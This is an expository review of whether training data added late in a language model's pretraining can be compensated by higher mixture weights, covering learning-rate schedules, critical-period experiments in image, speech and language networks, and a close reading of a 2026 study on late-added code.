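# Order and timing of training data in language models: whether data added late can be compensated by giving it more weight

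## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Developers give it text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one. They then adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The average prediction error is called the loss. A large training run uses trillions of tokens, most of them only once. The model is therefore trained on some documents while its parameters are still close to random, and on others when training is almost over.

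Developers rarely know at the start of a training run everything they will want from the finished model. Partway through, they may find that the data contain too little computer code, worked reasoning or safe conduct. Adding the missing data from that point on, in a larger share than they would otherwise have had, takes less computation than starting again. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, concluded that for code in small models a larger share cannot make up for the late start. How far this conclusion generalizes depends on what an experiment holds fixed, what it measures and when it measures it.

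### Phases and mixture weights

Language models are trained in phases, each starting from the parameters the previous phase produced. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model predicts the next token of a large general corpus. Midtraining keeps the same objective but mixes specialised data with general data. Post-training is everything after that, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers to prompts; preference training, which favours the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

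*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, gives current sizes for these phases. The largest of its six models, with 375 billion parameters, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining, where the data shifted towards long documents, reasoning, code and instruction-following. The team then used reinforcement learning to make five specialist versions, merged them into one model and finished with SFT on about 330 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3 used a much smaller share of its tokens after pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for its pretraining, 150 billion for midtraining and long-context training, and 45 billion for post-training. Data that first appeared in post-training therefore made up less than one percent of Olmo 3's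 training tokens.

The boundaries between training phases are conventions, and they can change. The K2 Team introduced records of models working through tasks with tools at the start of midtraining, rather than waiting until post-training. Liu and colleagues define midtraining by its position and by the general data it retains. If the mix contains no general data, they call the phase continued pretraining.

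A mixture weight is the share of training tokens that comes from one source during a phase. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the weights for a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens: 10.7% for one collection of synthetic mathematics, 5.6% for another, 5% for a set of instruction examples, and smaller shares for other sources, some below 1%. Reweighting means changing these shares as training proceeds, and here it mostly means raising the share of data that came late. The supply of data limits how far a developer can raise a weight without repeating documents. The instruction set held 16.8 billion tokens, of which the mix used 5 billion, so its weight could have tripled without repetition. The second mathematics collection held 5.62 billion tokens, and the mix used them all. Doubling its weight would have meant training on every document twice, which differs from training on twice as much new text.

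### Why the learning rate falls

After each batch of text, the training algorithm computes a direction to move the parameters. The learning rate sets how far they move. Most runs raise it from near zero during a short warmup and later reduce it. This later reduction is called learning-rate decay.

The reason is a trade-off that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, take from the theory of simple convex problems. After t steps at a learning rate η, the expected gap between the current loss and the best possible loss is at most

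(1 − ημ)^t · D² + ησ²

where D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, μ measures the curvature of the problem and σ² the noise in the updates, each of which rests on a small sample of text. A high rate makes the first term vanish quickly, so the model gets away from its random start. It also enlarges the second term, because the parameters keep jumping about in response to accidents of the latest batch. Early in training the first term dominates, and later the second does. Hence a high rate first and a low one afterwards. Bergsma and colleagues compared schedules over hundreds of models and found that a straight line down to zero did best at compute-optimal dataset sizes. One model of 610 million parameters reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with that schedule than after 200 with a decay to a tenth of the peak.

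Many large runs instead hold the learning rate constant for a long stretch before lowering it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of 7.1 trillion tokens that stayed at its peak rate for most of training and decayed only in the final phase. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the rate is constant for most of midtraining and falls to zero over the last 0.21 trillion tokens. The K2 Team held the rate constant to the end of pretraining in all but its smallest model, averaged the last checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) to get the effect of a decay, and lowered the rate in midtraining. Data added 80% of the way through training can therefore arrive when the rate is too low to change the model much in one run, but still at its peak in another.

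### What would count as compensation

A developer who finds a gap has three repairs to choose from, and experiments that test one of them do not settle the others.

- Reweighting within the budget keeps the total number of tokens fixed. The late source gets a higher weight for the remainder of the run, and everything else gets less.
- Extra tokens lengthen the run. Nothing has to give way, but the developer pays for more compute, and a fair comparison has to say whether the model that had the data early also gets a longer run.
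- Extra tokens with a rewarmed learning rate lengthen the run and also raise the rate again before a second decay, so that the new data move the parameters further.

*Zamba* (2024) provides some direct evidence that rewarming matters. After pretraining, its 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a mix of 40% new high-quality data and 60% original pretraining data. In this phase, raising the learning rate back to its maximum and decaying it again worked better than continuing from the low rate at which pretraining had ended. Both methods add the new data late, so the comparison doesn't show whether either matches a model that had the data from the start.

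The 60% of old data in Zamba's mix is an example of replay, which is meant to limit forgetting. All of a network's abilities share the same parameters, so an update that improves the prediction of code can worsen the prediction of something else. Plasticity is how readily a partly trained model changes in response to new data. The learning rate affects plasticity because it sets the size of each step, but the state of the network may matter as well. A model that has settled into one way of representing text may adapt poorly to another even when the steps are large. Liu and colleagues propose a plasticity window, a period of training when a model can still absorb new data at a high mixture weight. A model that adapts easily to new data may also lose old abilities easily.

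Forgetting is also why there are two measures of success. The first is the score when training ends, such as the loss on held-out code. The second is retention, which is how much of the ability remains after further training on something else. A model that saw code only in the last weeks of training has had no time to forget it, so testing at the end of training gives it an advantage over a model that saw code early. The ranking may change after both models are fine-tuned on customer-service dialogues. Retention matters most for safety training, since users of an open model often fine-tune it for their own purposes. A claim that late data can be compensated for must therefore specify the measure on which the late-data model matches the early-data model and the budget it uses to do so.

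### A worked example

If code makes up 10% of a 100-billion-token training run from the beginning, the model reads 10 billion tokens of code. If code is added only after the first 80 billion tokens, a weight of 50% over the remaining 20 billion gives the same 10 billion, which fully compensates for the late start in token count.

Now let the learning rate fall in a straight line from its peak to zero. The late code arrives when the rate is between 20% of the peak and nothing. To take this into account, count each token of code in proportion to the learning rate at which the model saw it. Write w(t) for the mixture weight of code after t tokens, η(t) for the learning rate, η_max for its peak and T for the length of the run. The learning-rate-weighted exposure is

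E = ∫₀ᵀ w(t) · η(t)/η_max dt

and its unit is the token at full rate. Over the whole run the relative rate η(t)/η_max traces a triangle with base 100 billion and height 1, whose area is 50 billion. Ten percent of that is 5 billion. Over the last 20 billion tokens the triangle has height 0.2 and an area of only 2 billion. To reach 5 billion, code would need a weight of 5/2, or 250%, which is impossible. The 50% mix that matched the token count delivers 1 billion, a fifth of the target, and pure code delivers two fifths.

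| Code starts after | Weight that matches the token count | Weight that matches the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 billion tokens | 20% | 40% |
| 68 billion tokens | 31% | 98% |
| 80 billion tokens | 50% | 250% |
| 90 billion tokens | 100% | 1,000% |

By this measure, reweighting within the budget becomes impossible soon after two thirds of the run. But this is mostly due to the learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, a weight of 50% matches both tokens and exposure. If the rate stays at its peak until 80 billion tokens and then falls linearly to zero, the weight must be 90%.

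The same arithmetic shows how the other two repairs differ. Suppose the linear run has ended with code at 50% over its last fifth, leaving it short by the equivalent of 4 billion code tokens at the peak learning rate. The learning rate is now zero, so extra tokens change nothing unless the developer raises it. At a tenth of the peak, closing the gap takes 40 billion tokens of pure code. If the developer returns the rate to its peak and lets it fall linearly to zero again, 8 billion are enough, but the larger steps may also overwrite what the model learned earlier.

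### Why this count is only rough

Theorists have for some time measured training time by the accumulated learning rate, which *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) calls intrinsic time. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) uses a weighted version for a single data source in its analysis of plain gradient descent on a simple quadratic loss. In that model, the initial error on features found only in the specialised data shrinks exponentially with this weighted sum. The loss also has a part that comes from noise, which depends on when the specialised updates happen as well as on their sum. The accumulated learning rate does not fully determine the loss in real training runs either. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) compares runs with equal sums and finds that those whose learning rate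 has fallen have lower loss, by an amount roughly proportional to the reduction in the rate.

Real runs also use adaptive optimisers, commonly AdamW, which divides a running average of recent gradients (the directions of improvement) by a running measure of their size. The size of the step therefore hardly depends on the size of the raw gradient, and doubling the share of code in a batch need not double code's effect on the update. The effective learning rate can also differ from the rate the developer sets. *Puro-2B* (2026), the report on a small model built on a budget of about $5,000, tracks both rates for one group of weights. In a run with another optimiser, Muon, the effective rate had already dropped early in training.

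The larger omission is forgetting. The integral gives a token from the first day full credit, although everything since has had the chance to undo its effect. AdamW makes part of this loss explicit through weight decay, a slight shrinking of all parameters at every step. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues show that the final parameters are a weighted average of all the updates, in which update i has the coefficient

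c_i = η_i λ · (1 − η_{i+1} λ)(1 − η_{i+2} λ) ⋯ (1 − η_T λ)

with λ for the strength of weight decay and T now for the number of steps. The first factor is the learning rate again. The product after it is the discount for age, one factor for each later step.

This discount changes the answer to the worked example greatly, by an amount that depends on the timescale 1/(ηλ), which is approximately the number of steps the average covers at the peak learning rate. If the timescale is 0.3 of the run, code that starts at 80 billion tokens needs a weight of about 126% to match the early code, which is still impossible. If it is 0.105 of the run, a weight of 57% is enough. Both timescales occur in the experiments in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025). The 250% figure therefore shows how much a decaying learning rate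 can reduce the influence of late data, but it is not a limit that holds for every run.

The coefficients don't fully measure a batch's influence either, because they don't account for how each update depended on the parameters at the time. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness took finished models and measured their loss on each training batch, in the order the batches were seen. Loss on early batches was about as high as on text the models had never seen, even where the coefficients gave those batches some weight, because the parameters had since moved to a region where the old updates no longer helped. Loss was lowest on batches seen late in training, but when the learning rate decayed to zero, the lowest point came somewhat before the end, because the final steps were too small to have much effect.

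### Two opposed intuitions

That measurement supports a common view that a model best retains the data it was trained on last. On this view, late data need less weight than early data, and developers are right to save their best text for the end. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same advice from a regression model with a constant learning rate and batch size. They find that clean data belong at the end because the effect of late noise has no time to fade. However, they add that conventional schedules have lowered the learning rate by then, so the model learns least per token when it is trained on the best data.

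The opposite view is that early data shape what the model learns from later data. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports experiments with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters in which only the early data varied. Models that began on text from a different distribution were consistently worse at learning the English that followed. The effect appeared in models with little capacity relative to their data, and the title suggests that it is weaker in larger models. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the order. They moved a small, chosen part of the training data to the front, and the model kept an advantage in validation loss through 100 billion tokens. The mixture weights over the whole run were the same in both orders, so token counts cannot explain the advantage.

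If early data work in this way, giving late data more weight may not compensate for the delay, even at a high learning rate, because the network has already organised itself around something else. The extreme case is a critical period, an early stretch of training in which missing or damaged data leave a deficit that later good data do not remove.

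## Critical periods in image, speech and language networks

The idea of a critical period comes from biology. A kitten that cannot see through one eye early in development permanently loses vision in that eye, while the same deprivation later does little lasting harm. The usual explanation is that biochemical changes make it harder for an ageing brain to form new connections. Artificial networks don't undergo these changes, so a critical period in them would have to come from the learning process.

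### Blurred pictures first, sharp pictures later

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a cataract in an image classifier. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. For the first part of training, they shrank every picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network on the sharp originals for 160 epochs (passes through the training set), as many as a control network received from the start. The late data had a weight of 100% and displaced no other data, so the experiment tested the extra-tokens repair under favorable conditions.

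If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network still ended with much lower accuracy than the control, and up to three times the control's error rate. To find when the network was most vulnerable, Achille and colleagues also blurred the pictures for 40 epochs at a time and varied when the blur began. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast. Once accuracy had levelled off, blurring the pictures had little or no effect.

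Recovery also depended on the kind of damage. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels recovered fully. Replacing the pictures with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them did. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred photographs that fine detail doesn't exist.

Their explanation rests on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on its weights (the parameters on its connections). If the weights w change by a small amount δw, the predicted probabilities shift by an amount roughly proportional to δwᵀ F δw, where

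F = E[ ∇log p_w(y|x) · ∇log p_w(y|x)ᵀ ]

and the average runs over pictures x from the dataset and labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. A weight with low Fisher information can change without much effect. The sum of the diagonal of F gives a single number for a layer or for the whole network. One might expect this number to grow as the network learns. In fact it rose steeply in the early epochs and then fell, even as accuracy went on improving slowly, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed the same curve.

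A normally trained network held most of its Fisher information in the middle layers, which process detail at an intermediate scale. After 100 epochs of blur, the highest layers held the largest share. If the blur ended early, the information moved back towards the middle layers, but if it ended late, the distribution stayed as it was and the first layer never developed filters for fine detail. Achille and colleagues call this a loss of information plasticity.

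Learning-rate decay might instead explain the critical period. The rate started at 0.05 and shrank by 3% each epoch, so after 60 epochs it was 16% of its initial value. If the schedule continued through the change of data, the network's exposure to sharp images over the next 160 epochs, weighted by learning rate, was only 16% of the control's. Achille and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at a constant rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one. But the constant rate was 0.001, which the decaying schedule reaches only after about 128 epochs. The experiment therefore shows that a critical period can arise without decay, but not what would have happened with larger steps.

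### A network simple enough to analyse

More evidence that decay is not the only cause comes from Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, W = W_D ⋯ W_2 W_1, with nothing nonlinear in between. It can compute nothing that a single matrix could not, but it learns differently. A matrix can be split into independent input-output patterns, each with a strength σ called its singular value. In a network of depth D that starts from small weights, each strength changes at the rate

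dσ/dt = −D · σ^(2 − 2/D) · g

where g is the slope of the loss along that pattern. With one layer the exponent is zero, and a pattern's growth does not depend on its present strength. With two layers growth is proportional to σ, and with three to σ^(4/3). A pattern that is ahead therefore grows faster, and its lead compounds more strongly in deeper networks.

Kleinman and colleagues first built a network with two parallel pathways, analogous to two eyes, and blocked learning in one of them for the first 150 epochs. The open pathway learned every pattern, which left no error for the blocked one to correct when it could learn again. A block of the same length starting at epoch 750 had no effect. The early block permanently changed how the network divided the work between the pathways, but the combined output was equally good in all cases.

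Their second experiment did produce a worse score. The network had to fill in a 100 × 100 matrix from 2,000 known entries. It trained first on a matrix made of ten patterns and then, for 30,000 epochs, on one made of five. A three-layer network that had trained long enough on the first matrix reconstructed the second less accurately than a network trained on the second from the start. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay did not cause the difference. The extra patterns survived because many matrices agree with the 2,000 known entries, and the network settled on one close to the matrix it already produced.

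More distinct data removed the problem. In another version, the network was first trained on 1,000 entries of the final matrix, with more added later. This early training left a deficit when the total reached only 1,250 or 1,500 entries, but not when much more data was added. In this model, late data can therefore compensate if they contain enough new information to rule out the old solution, but tens of thousands of further passes over too few entries do not help. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because they are nonlinear and are trained on most of their text only once.

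### Restarting the learning rate

The original work did not test a return to a large learning rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet-18, another common image network, and found the same lasting deficit when the learning rate began at 0.1 and again shrank by 3% per epoch. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 as the clean pictures arrived, the gap to the control almost closed. Higher restart rates gave higher final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur widened the gap, whereas the ordinary schedule would have been at about 0.054 or 0.030 at those points.

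Pawlak took the same approach to a second problem, warm-starting, in which the network trained first on only 1,000 clean images and later on the full dataset. Without resetting the learning rate, this did more lasting damage than the image corruptions Pawlak tested. Resetting it to its initial value eliminated the deficit.

Since the networks had the same history of bad data and then saw the same good data, most of the deficit must have come from the size of the training steps after the switch. The original claim that no amount of additional training can repair the damage holds for training at a low learning rate. The distribution of Fisher information may likewise have frozen because the steps were too small to reorganise the network, although Pawlak did not measure Fisher information after a restart. Entrenched features could explain the small gap that remained after training on blurred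 images.

This repair would save a developer little training, because the restarted network needed 160 clean epochs, as many as the control needed from a random start. Pawlak's result is better evidence about the cause of the deficit than about whether late data can repair a network with less training than starting over.

A network can also have a deficit that average accuracy doesn't show. When Pawlak corrupted only some of the ten classes during the first phase, overall accuracy stayed high, but the network often assigned pictures from clean classes to the corrupted ones. Restarting the learning rate was less effective against this kind of error. A developer who adds a missing type of data late would need to test that type separately, and also check whether performance on other types has become worse.

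### Learning a second language late

People who start learning a second language after childhood usually master it less well than those who start earlier. Adults who stop using their first language rarely forget it, whereas young children can lose theirs completely. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested for both of these critical period effects in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in masked tokens. Both models are small, with fewer than 140 million parameters each.

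In the main experiment, the first language was German or Finnish and the second was English, with 600 million tokens of each. Late learners made six passes through the first language and then six through English. Simultaneous learners alternated between the two from the beginning, also for six passes each. Both groups therefore trained on 3.6 billion tokens of English, and only the timing and concentration of that English differed. The tests measured how well the models predicted English text, whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and how well they performed language tasks after fine-tuning.

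Models that learned English late slightly outperformed those that learned both languages simultaneously, more clearly in RoBERTa than in GPT-2. With 48 passes per language instead of six, which delayed English much more, the two groups performed almost equally. Models trained on English alone did best, but they had seen twice as much English.

The learning rate helps explain this. Constantinescu and colleagues restarted it when English began, and they acknowledge that the restart may have raised plasticity artificially. Ignoring warmup, the restart gave late and simultaneous learners the same exposure to English by the measure from the first section. A simultaneous learner sees English at a weight of 50% while the rate falls linearly to zero over 7.2 billion tokens, which is equivalent to 1.8 billion tokens at the full rate. A late learner sees only English for 3.6 billion tokens with a new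 linear decay, which is also equivalent to 1.8 billion. The late learner would have received half as much if one schedule had covered both phases. The experiment thus shows that late data can compensate for a delay when the schedule gives it as much influence as data spread throughout training. It doesn't test a late start at a learning rate that is already low.

The late learners also had the advantage of being tested directly after training on English alone, when they no longer had to retain German or Finnish. To see what happened to the first language, Constantinescu and colleagues reversed the order and put English first. The models lost almost all their ability to predict English text soon after the switch, so they showed neither side of the human pattern. Replay, in which models continued to train on English alongside the new language, prevented this loss. It hindered learning of the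 new language in GPT-2 but helped it in RoBERTa.

### What an artificial loss of plasticity does

Constantinescu and colleagues then created a critical period on purpose, using elastic weight consolidation (EWC). This method uses Fisher information to protect what a network has already learned. After training on the first language, it adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_second(θ) + λ · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

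Here θ*_i is the value of parameter i at the end of the first language, F_i is its Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a parameter grows with its importance to the first language, so parameters that mattered little can still change freely.

With EWC, the models showed both human effects. They retained much more of the first language and learned the second much less well. A strong penalty preserved the first language fully but almost prevented learning of the second, and a weak one did the reverse. Longer training didn't remove this trade-off. Even with 48 passes, performance in the second language levelled off at a point set by the penalty's strength, λ, so the penalty limited how much the models could eventually learn, not just how fast they learned it. If ordinary training had reduced plasticity in this way, adding more late data of the same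 kind would have helped little.

In a small follow-up, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a two-layer GPT-2 with 7 million parameters on English and then on German or Finnish. They compared its hidden states (the numbers that each layer computes for a sentence) before and after training on the second language. EWC reduced the movement of parameters, weighted by their Fisher information, by about 6%, but changed the average similarity of the hidden states in the two main layers by less than 0.001. EWC had a somewhat larger effect on the layer that first converts English tokens into numbers.

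This is weak evidence about plasticity. The English model had completed only 70 training steps, each condition had one run, and the penalty may have been too weak. Benymon and colleagues did not vary when the second language began, so their experiment cannot reveal a critical period. It does show that constraining a model's parameters need not produce a comparable change in its internal representation of sentences.

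### Speech models and a forgotten language

A late start in a language is most audible in a person's accent, so speech is a natural place to look for critical periods. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabelled audio, on recordings of parents talking to young children. They trained it on a first language for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then on a second language for 120,000 steps in every run. They tested whether the model could identify which of two short sound sequences matched a third spoken by someone else.

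Models that started English later scored as well or better on it, whether their first language was Japanese or French. Longer training on the first language did not protect it either. When English came first, the models trained on it longest lost the most English accuracy after switching, while those that switched early improved on English during training on the other language.

However, no late learner matched a model trained only on English, even though both had 120,000 steps of English in the final stage. The shortfall was greatest after a brief first phase, the opposite of what a closing critical period would produce. The training method may be part of the cause. HuBERT learns to predict labels that an earlier version of the model assigns to the audio, and for the late learners that earlier version had been trained on a different language. Koga and colleagues also say the training procedure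 may have limited the results.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) showed that speech recognition models with equal scores can still differ because of their training history. They started from the case of international adoptees, who can lose all conscious knowledge of their birth language yet relearn its sounds unusually quickly. The models were trained on one language for up to 8,400 updates and then entirely on another. The languages were English, French and German, with about 1,000 hours of speech each.

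Plantinga and colleagues removed the usual learning-rate decay so that smaller updates late in training would not by themselves preserve the first language. The switch to the second language also came before the 12,000-update warmup was due to finish, so the networks learned most of the second language at a higher learning rate than the first.

After a model switched from German to French, its German recognition fell within 4,000 updates to the level obtained with scrambled audio, so by this measure it retained no German. Its next-token prediction accuracy in French reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French. Both models received the same total number of updates, so the switched model had fewer of them in that language, but its score shows no lasting deficit in French.

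When trained on German, the model that had once known it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model, and in 12.8% fewer than a model that had learned English before French. The second comparison shows that the advantage did not come just from having learned another language first. When Plantinga and colleagues swapped layers between models, the advantage shrank most when they replaced the lowest third of the audio encoder. These layers represent acoustic features that later layers use to recognise speech sounds.

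More early exposure did not always increase a model's resemblance to a first-language model. In three of the four language pairs examined for this, the resemblance peaked after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then declined slightly. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that early features became entrenched because later learning built on them, and that the model did not lose its capacity to learn.

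### Lost plasticity, entrenched features or neither

The term "critical period" is used for different kinds of failure. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes a network that becomes hard to train as a whole from the linear networks of Kleinman and colleagues, in which one half of the network takes over the function of the other half, which was deliberately damaged.

 

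Most of the deficit after training on blurred pictures comes from lost plasticity, since Pawlak restored most of the accuracy by restoring the step size. The loss was largely due to the training schedule, which a developer can change to reverse it, though this requires more computation and causes more forgetting. EWC also reduces plasticity, but in that case the experimenters imposed the reduction.

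Entrenched early features better explain the results in the linear networks, which had a constant learning rate, and the relearning advantage in speech. They may also explain the gap that remained after a restart in the blur experiments. Entrenchment can hurt performance, as in matrix completion, or help a model relearn a lost language.

Constantinescu and colleagues found no critical period for a second language in text models, and Koga and colleagues found none in speech models. Both experiments gave the second language a long training phase of its own. Liu and colleagues' plasticity window concerns a harder case for late data, in which code shares the rest of pretraining with general text.

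## Code added late to web-text pretraining at higher mixture weights

Code added partway through pretraining has to share the remaining tokens with web text, and the learning rate keeps falling. The late language learners faced neither constraint. Liu and colleagues tested this case and concluded that a higher mixture weight cannot make up for a later start. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because starting later also changed how much code the models were trained on and how large the updates from that code were.

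### The training runs

Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages. Every run lasted 128 billion tokens, or about 61,000 steps. Specialised data replaced web text, so the experiment tested reweighting within a fixed token budget. The learning rate rose to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 10% of training, then followed a cosine curve down to 10⁻⁶, falling slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.

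The code came from the training set of StarCoder, a code model, and covered many programming languages. Its 196 billion tokens were enough to use any mixture weight without repeating data. The standard code mix had a weight of 20% and began 12.6 billion tokens into training. Smaller sources started later so that they would not run out. Mathematics was added at 42 billion tokens with a weight of 12%, and instructions, general knowledge and filtered web pages were added at 84 billion.

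After pretraining, each model went through SFT on one of four small datasets. The one for code, which Liu and colleagues call Pycode, held 5,000 samples of Python. They then measured the loss on held-out Python, and on held-out C4 to see how much general language ability remained after SFT. Both losses are averaged over five random seeds for each pretrained model. Averaging reduces the noise from SFT, but it doesn't show how much two pretraining runs with the same settings would differ.

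The standard code mix helped on both measures. In the 160-million-parameter model, it lowered the Python loss from 2.314 to 2.134, so the model gave the correct token about 20% more probability on geometric average. The C4 loss fell from 5.254 to 5.079, even though this model had trained on less web text than the control. In the 410-million-parameter model, the Python loss fell by the same amount, and the C4 loss fell from 5.032 to 4.608. Code in pretraining therefore reduced the damage that SFT on Python did to general ability.

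Training for all these models, including the controls, ended with SFT on Python at a high learning rate. The peak rate in SFT was 10⁻³ for the 70-million-parameter model and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the 160-million-parameter one, both above the peak in pretraining. SFT took about 300 steps, with a batch size of 64 and four passes through 5,000 samples. The advantage of code in pretraining remained after SFT. But 5,000 samples can't replace billions of tokens of new code, so SFT did not test whether late code works better after the learning rate is rewarmed.

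### Later starts and heavier mixes

An earlier version of the paper contains the simplest timing test. Liu and colleagues held the weight of code at 20% and moved only the starting point. The 160-million-parameter model reached a Python loss of 2.205 when code began at 12 billion tokens and 2.374 when it began at 105 billion. Without any code, the loss was 2.382. The late start thus gave about 5% of the gain from the early one. (The February 2026 version has somewhat different losses for the same models, so figures from the two versions aren't directly comparable.)

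The earliest start was not always the best. In the 70-million-parameter model, code that began at 42 billion tokens gave a loss of 2.505, slightly lower than the 2.530 for the standard mix, which began at 12.6 billion.

In the February 2026 version, Liu and colleagues varied both when code was added, from 12 to 105 billion tokens into training, and its weight in the mixture, from 10% to 80%. They ran this test only on the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. The best weight depended strongly on the starting point. With an early start, 80% code gave the lowest Python loss of all. With a start at 105 billion tokens, the order was reversed, and 80% code did substantially worse than 10%.

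To test compensation, they followed a path along which the code came later but with a higher weight:

- 10% code from 42 billion tokens
- 20% code from 63 billion tokens
- 30% code from 84 billion tokens

The loss rose along this path, whereas it would have stayed about the same if extra weight could compensate for the delay. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model late in pretraining may lack the plasticity to adapt to a high weight of specialised data (the plasticity window mentioned in the first section).

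The timing test at a constant weight can't establish this, because starting later also reduces the amount of code. At a weight of 20%, starting at 12.6 billion tokens gives 23.1 billion tokens of code, while starting at 105 billion gives only 4.6 billion. The amount of code also complicates the excellent result from 80% code with an early start. If code began at 12.6 billion tokens, it would make up 72% of all the training data, so one would expect the model to be good at Python. The compensation path is better evidence, because its later models were trained on more code than the first.

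The two versions also differ on how much the weight matters. In the earlier one, Liu and colleagues describe its effect at a given starting point as modest, and the gap between the best and worst weights is about half as large at 105 billion tokens as at 63 billion. In the February version, they call the disadvantage of 80% code at 105 billion substantial. The reversal therefore appears at the starting point where the weight mattered least in the earlier version.

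### Proximity between datasets

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of midtraining as a bridge. Web text and Python use very different tokens, and a mix containing code lies between them, so SFT has less distance to cover. To measure the distance, they count how often each token occurs in two datasets and combine three comparisons:

similarity = 0.4 · cosine + 0.3 · Jaccard + 0.3 · JS

The cosine term is the cosine of the angle between the two datasets' token-frequency vectors. The Jaccard term is the number of distinct tokens in both datasets divided by the number in at least one. The last term is a similarity based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The similarity between C4 and Pycode was 0.54, and mixing StarCoder's data into C4 raised it to about 0.7.

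The proximity advantage of a mix is how much closer the mix is to the SFT dataset than C4 is. Across pairs of mixes and SFT datasets, this advantage had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement in loss in the 70-million-parameter model. Many pairs had an advantage close to zero, so a few pairs involving code or mathematics probably account for much of this correlation.

Differences in start time also complicate the comparison between domains. The instruction mix brought little benefit, but it entered at 84 billion tokens with a weight of 5%, so it supplied only 2.2 billion tokens of instructions, less than a tenth of the code in the standard mix. Liu and colleagues conclude that instruction data are a weak bridge. The same data might have helped more with an earlier start, although the supply of 3.5 billion tokens would have required an even lower weight.

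A mix with 80% code is closer to Python than a mix with 10%, whether it is added at 12 or 105 billion tokens. If proximity alone determined the results, the 80% mix should do better at both points. The explanation therefore also needs plasticity, or something else that changes during training.

### A bound on forgetting

Liu and colleagues combine the two ideas in an upper bound on forgetting. Suppose that midtraining begins from a checkpoint with parameters θ_t and moves them by δ(t, w), which depends on the starting point t and the weight w. SFT then takes K steps of size η. The loss on general text, J_P, rises during SFT by at most

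−η · Σ_k ⟨∇J_P(θ_k), ∇J_T(θ_k)⟩ + L_P · η · [ (J_T(θ_t) − J_T*) + ⟨∇J_T(θ_t), δ(t, w)⟩ + ½ L_T · α² · G(w)² · S(t)² ]

where J_T is the loss on the SFT task, J_T* its lowest possible value and ⟨ , ⟩ the inner product, which is positive when two directions roughly agree. The sum runs over the parameters θ_k at each step of SFT. L_P and L_T limit how sharply the two losses can curve. The terms have the following meanings:

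- The sum over k measures conflict during SFT. If the direction that improves Python also improves general text, the inner products are positive and the minus sign lowers the bound. If the directions conflict, the bound rises.
- J_T(θ_t) − J_T* is how much the model still has to learn about the task when midtraining begins. A model far from the best Python loss needs larger changes in SFT, and these can do more damage.
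- ⟨∇J_T(θ_t), δ(t, w)⟩ is the benefit of midtraining. It is negative, and so lowers the bound, if midtraining moved the parameters in a direction that reduces the Python loss.
- The last term is a penalty for moving too far, since a direction that helps at first may stop helping after a long step. It grows with the step size α, with G(w), the largest gradient at that mixture weight, and with S(t), the total plasticity during midtraining.

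S(t) is the sum of a factor s over the steps of midtraining. Each update is multiplied by s, which lies between 0 and 1 and never increases during training. Liu and colleagues assume this decline rather than derive it. They say s stands for lost plasticity or anything else that gives later updates less effect than earlier ones. Ordinary learning rate decay would fit that description, so the bound can't be used to tell whether a network has become rigid or is still adaptable but receives smaller updates.

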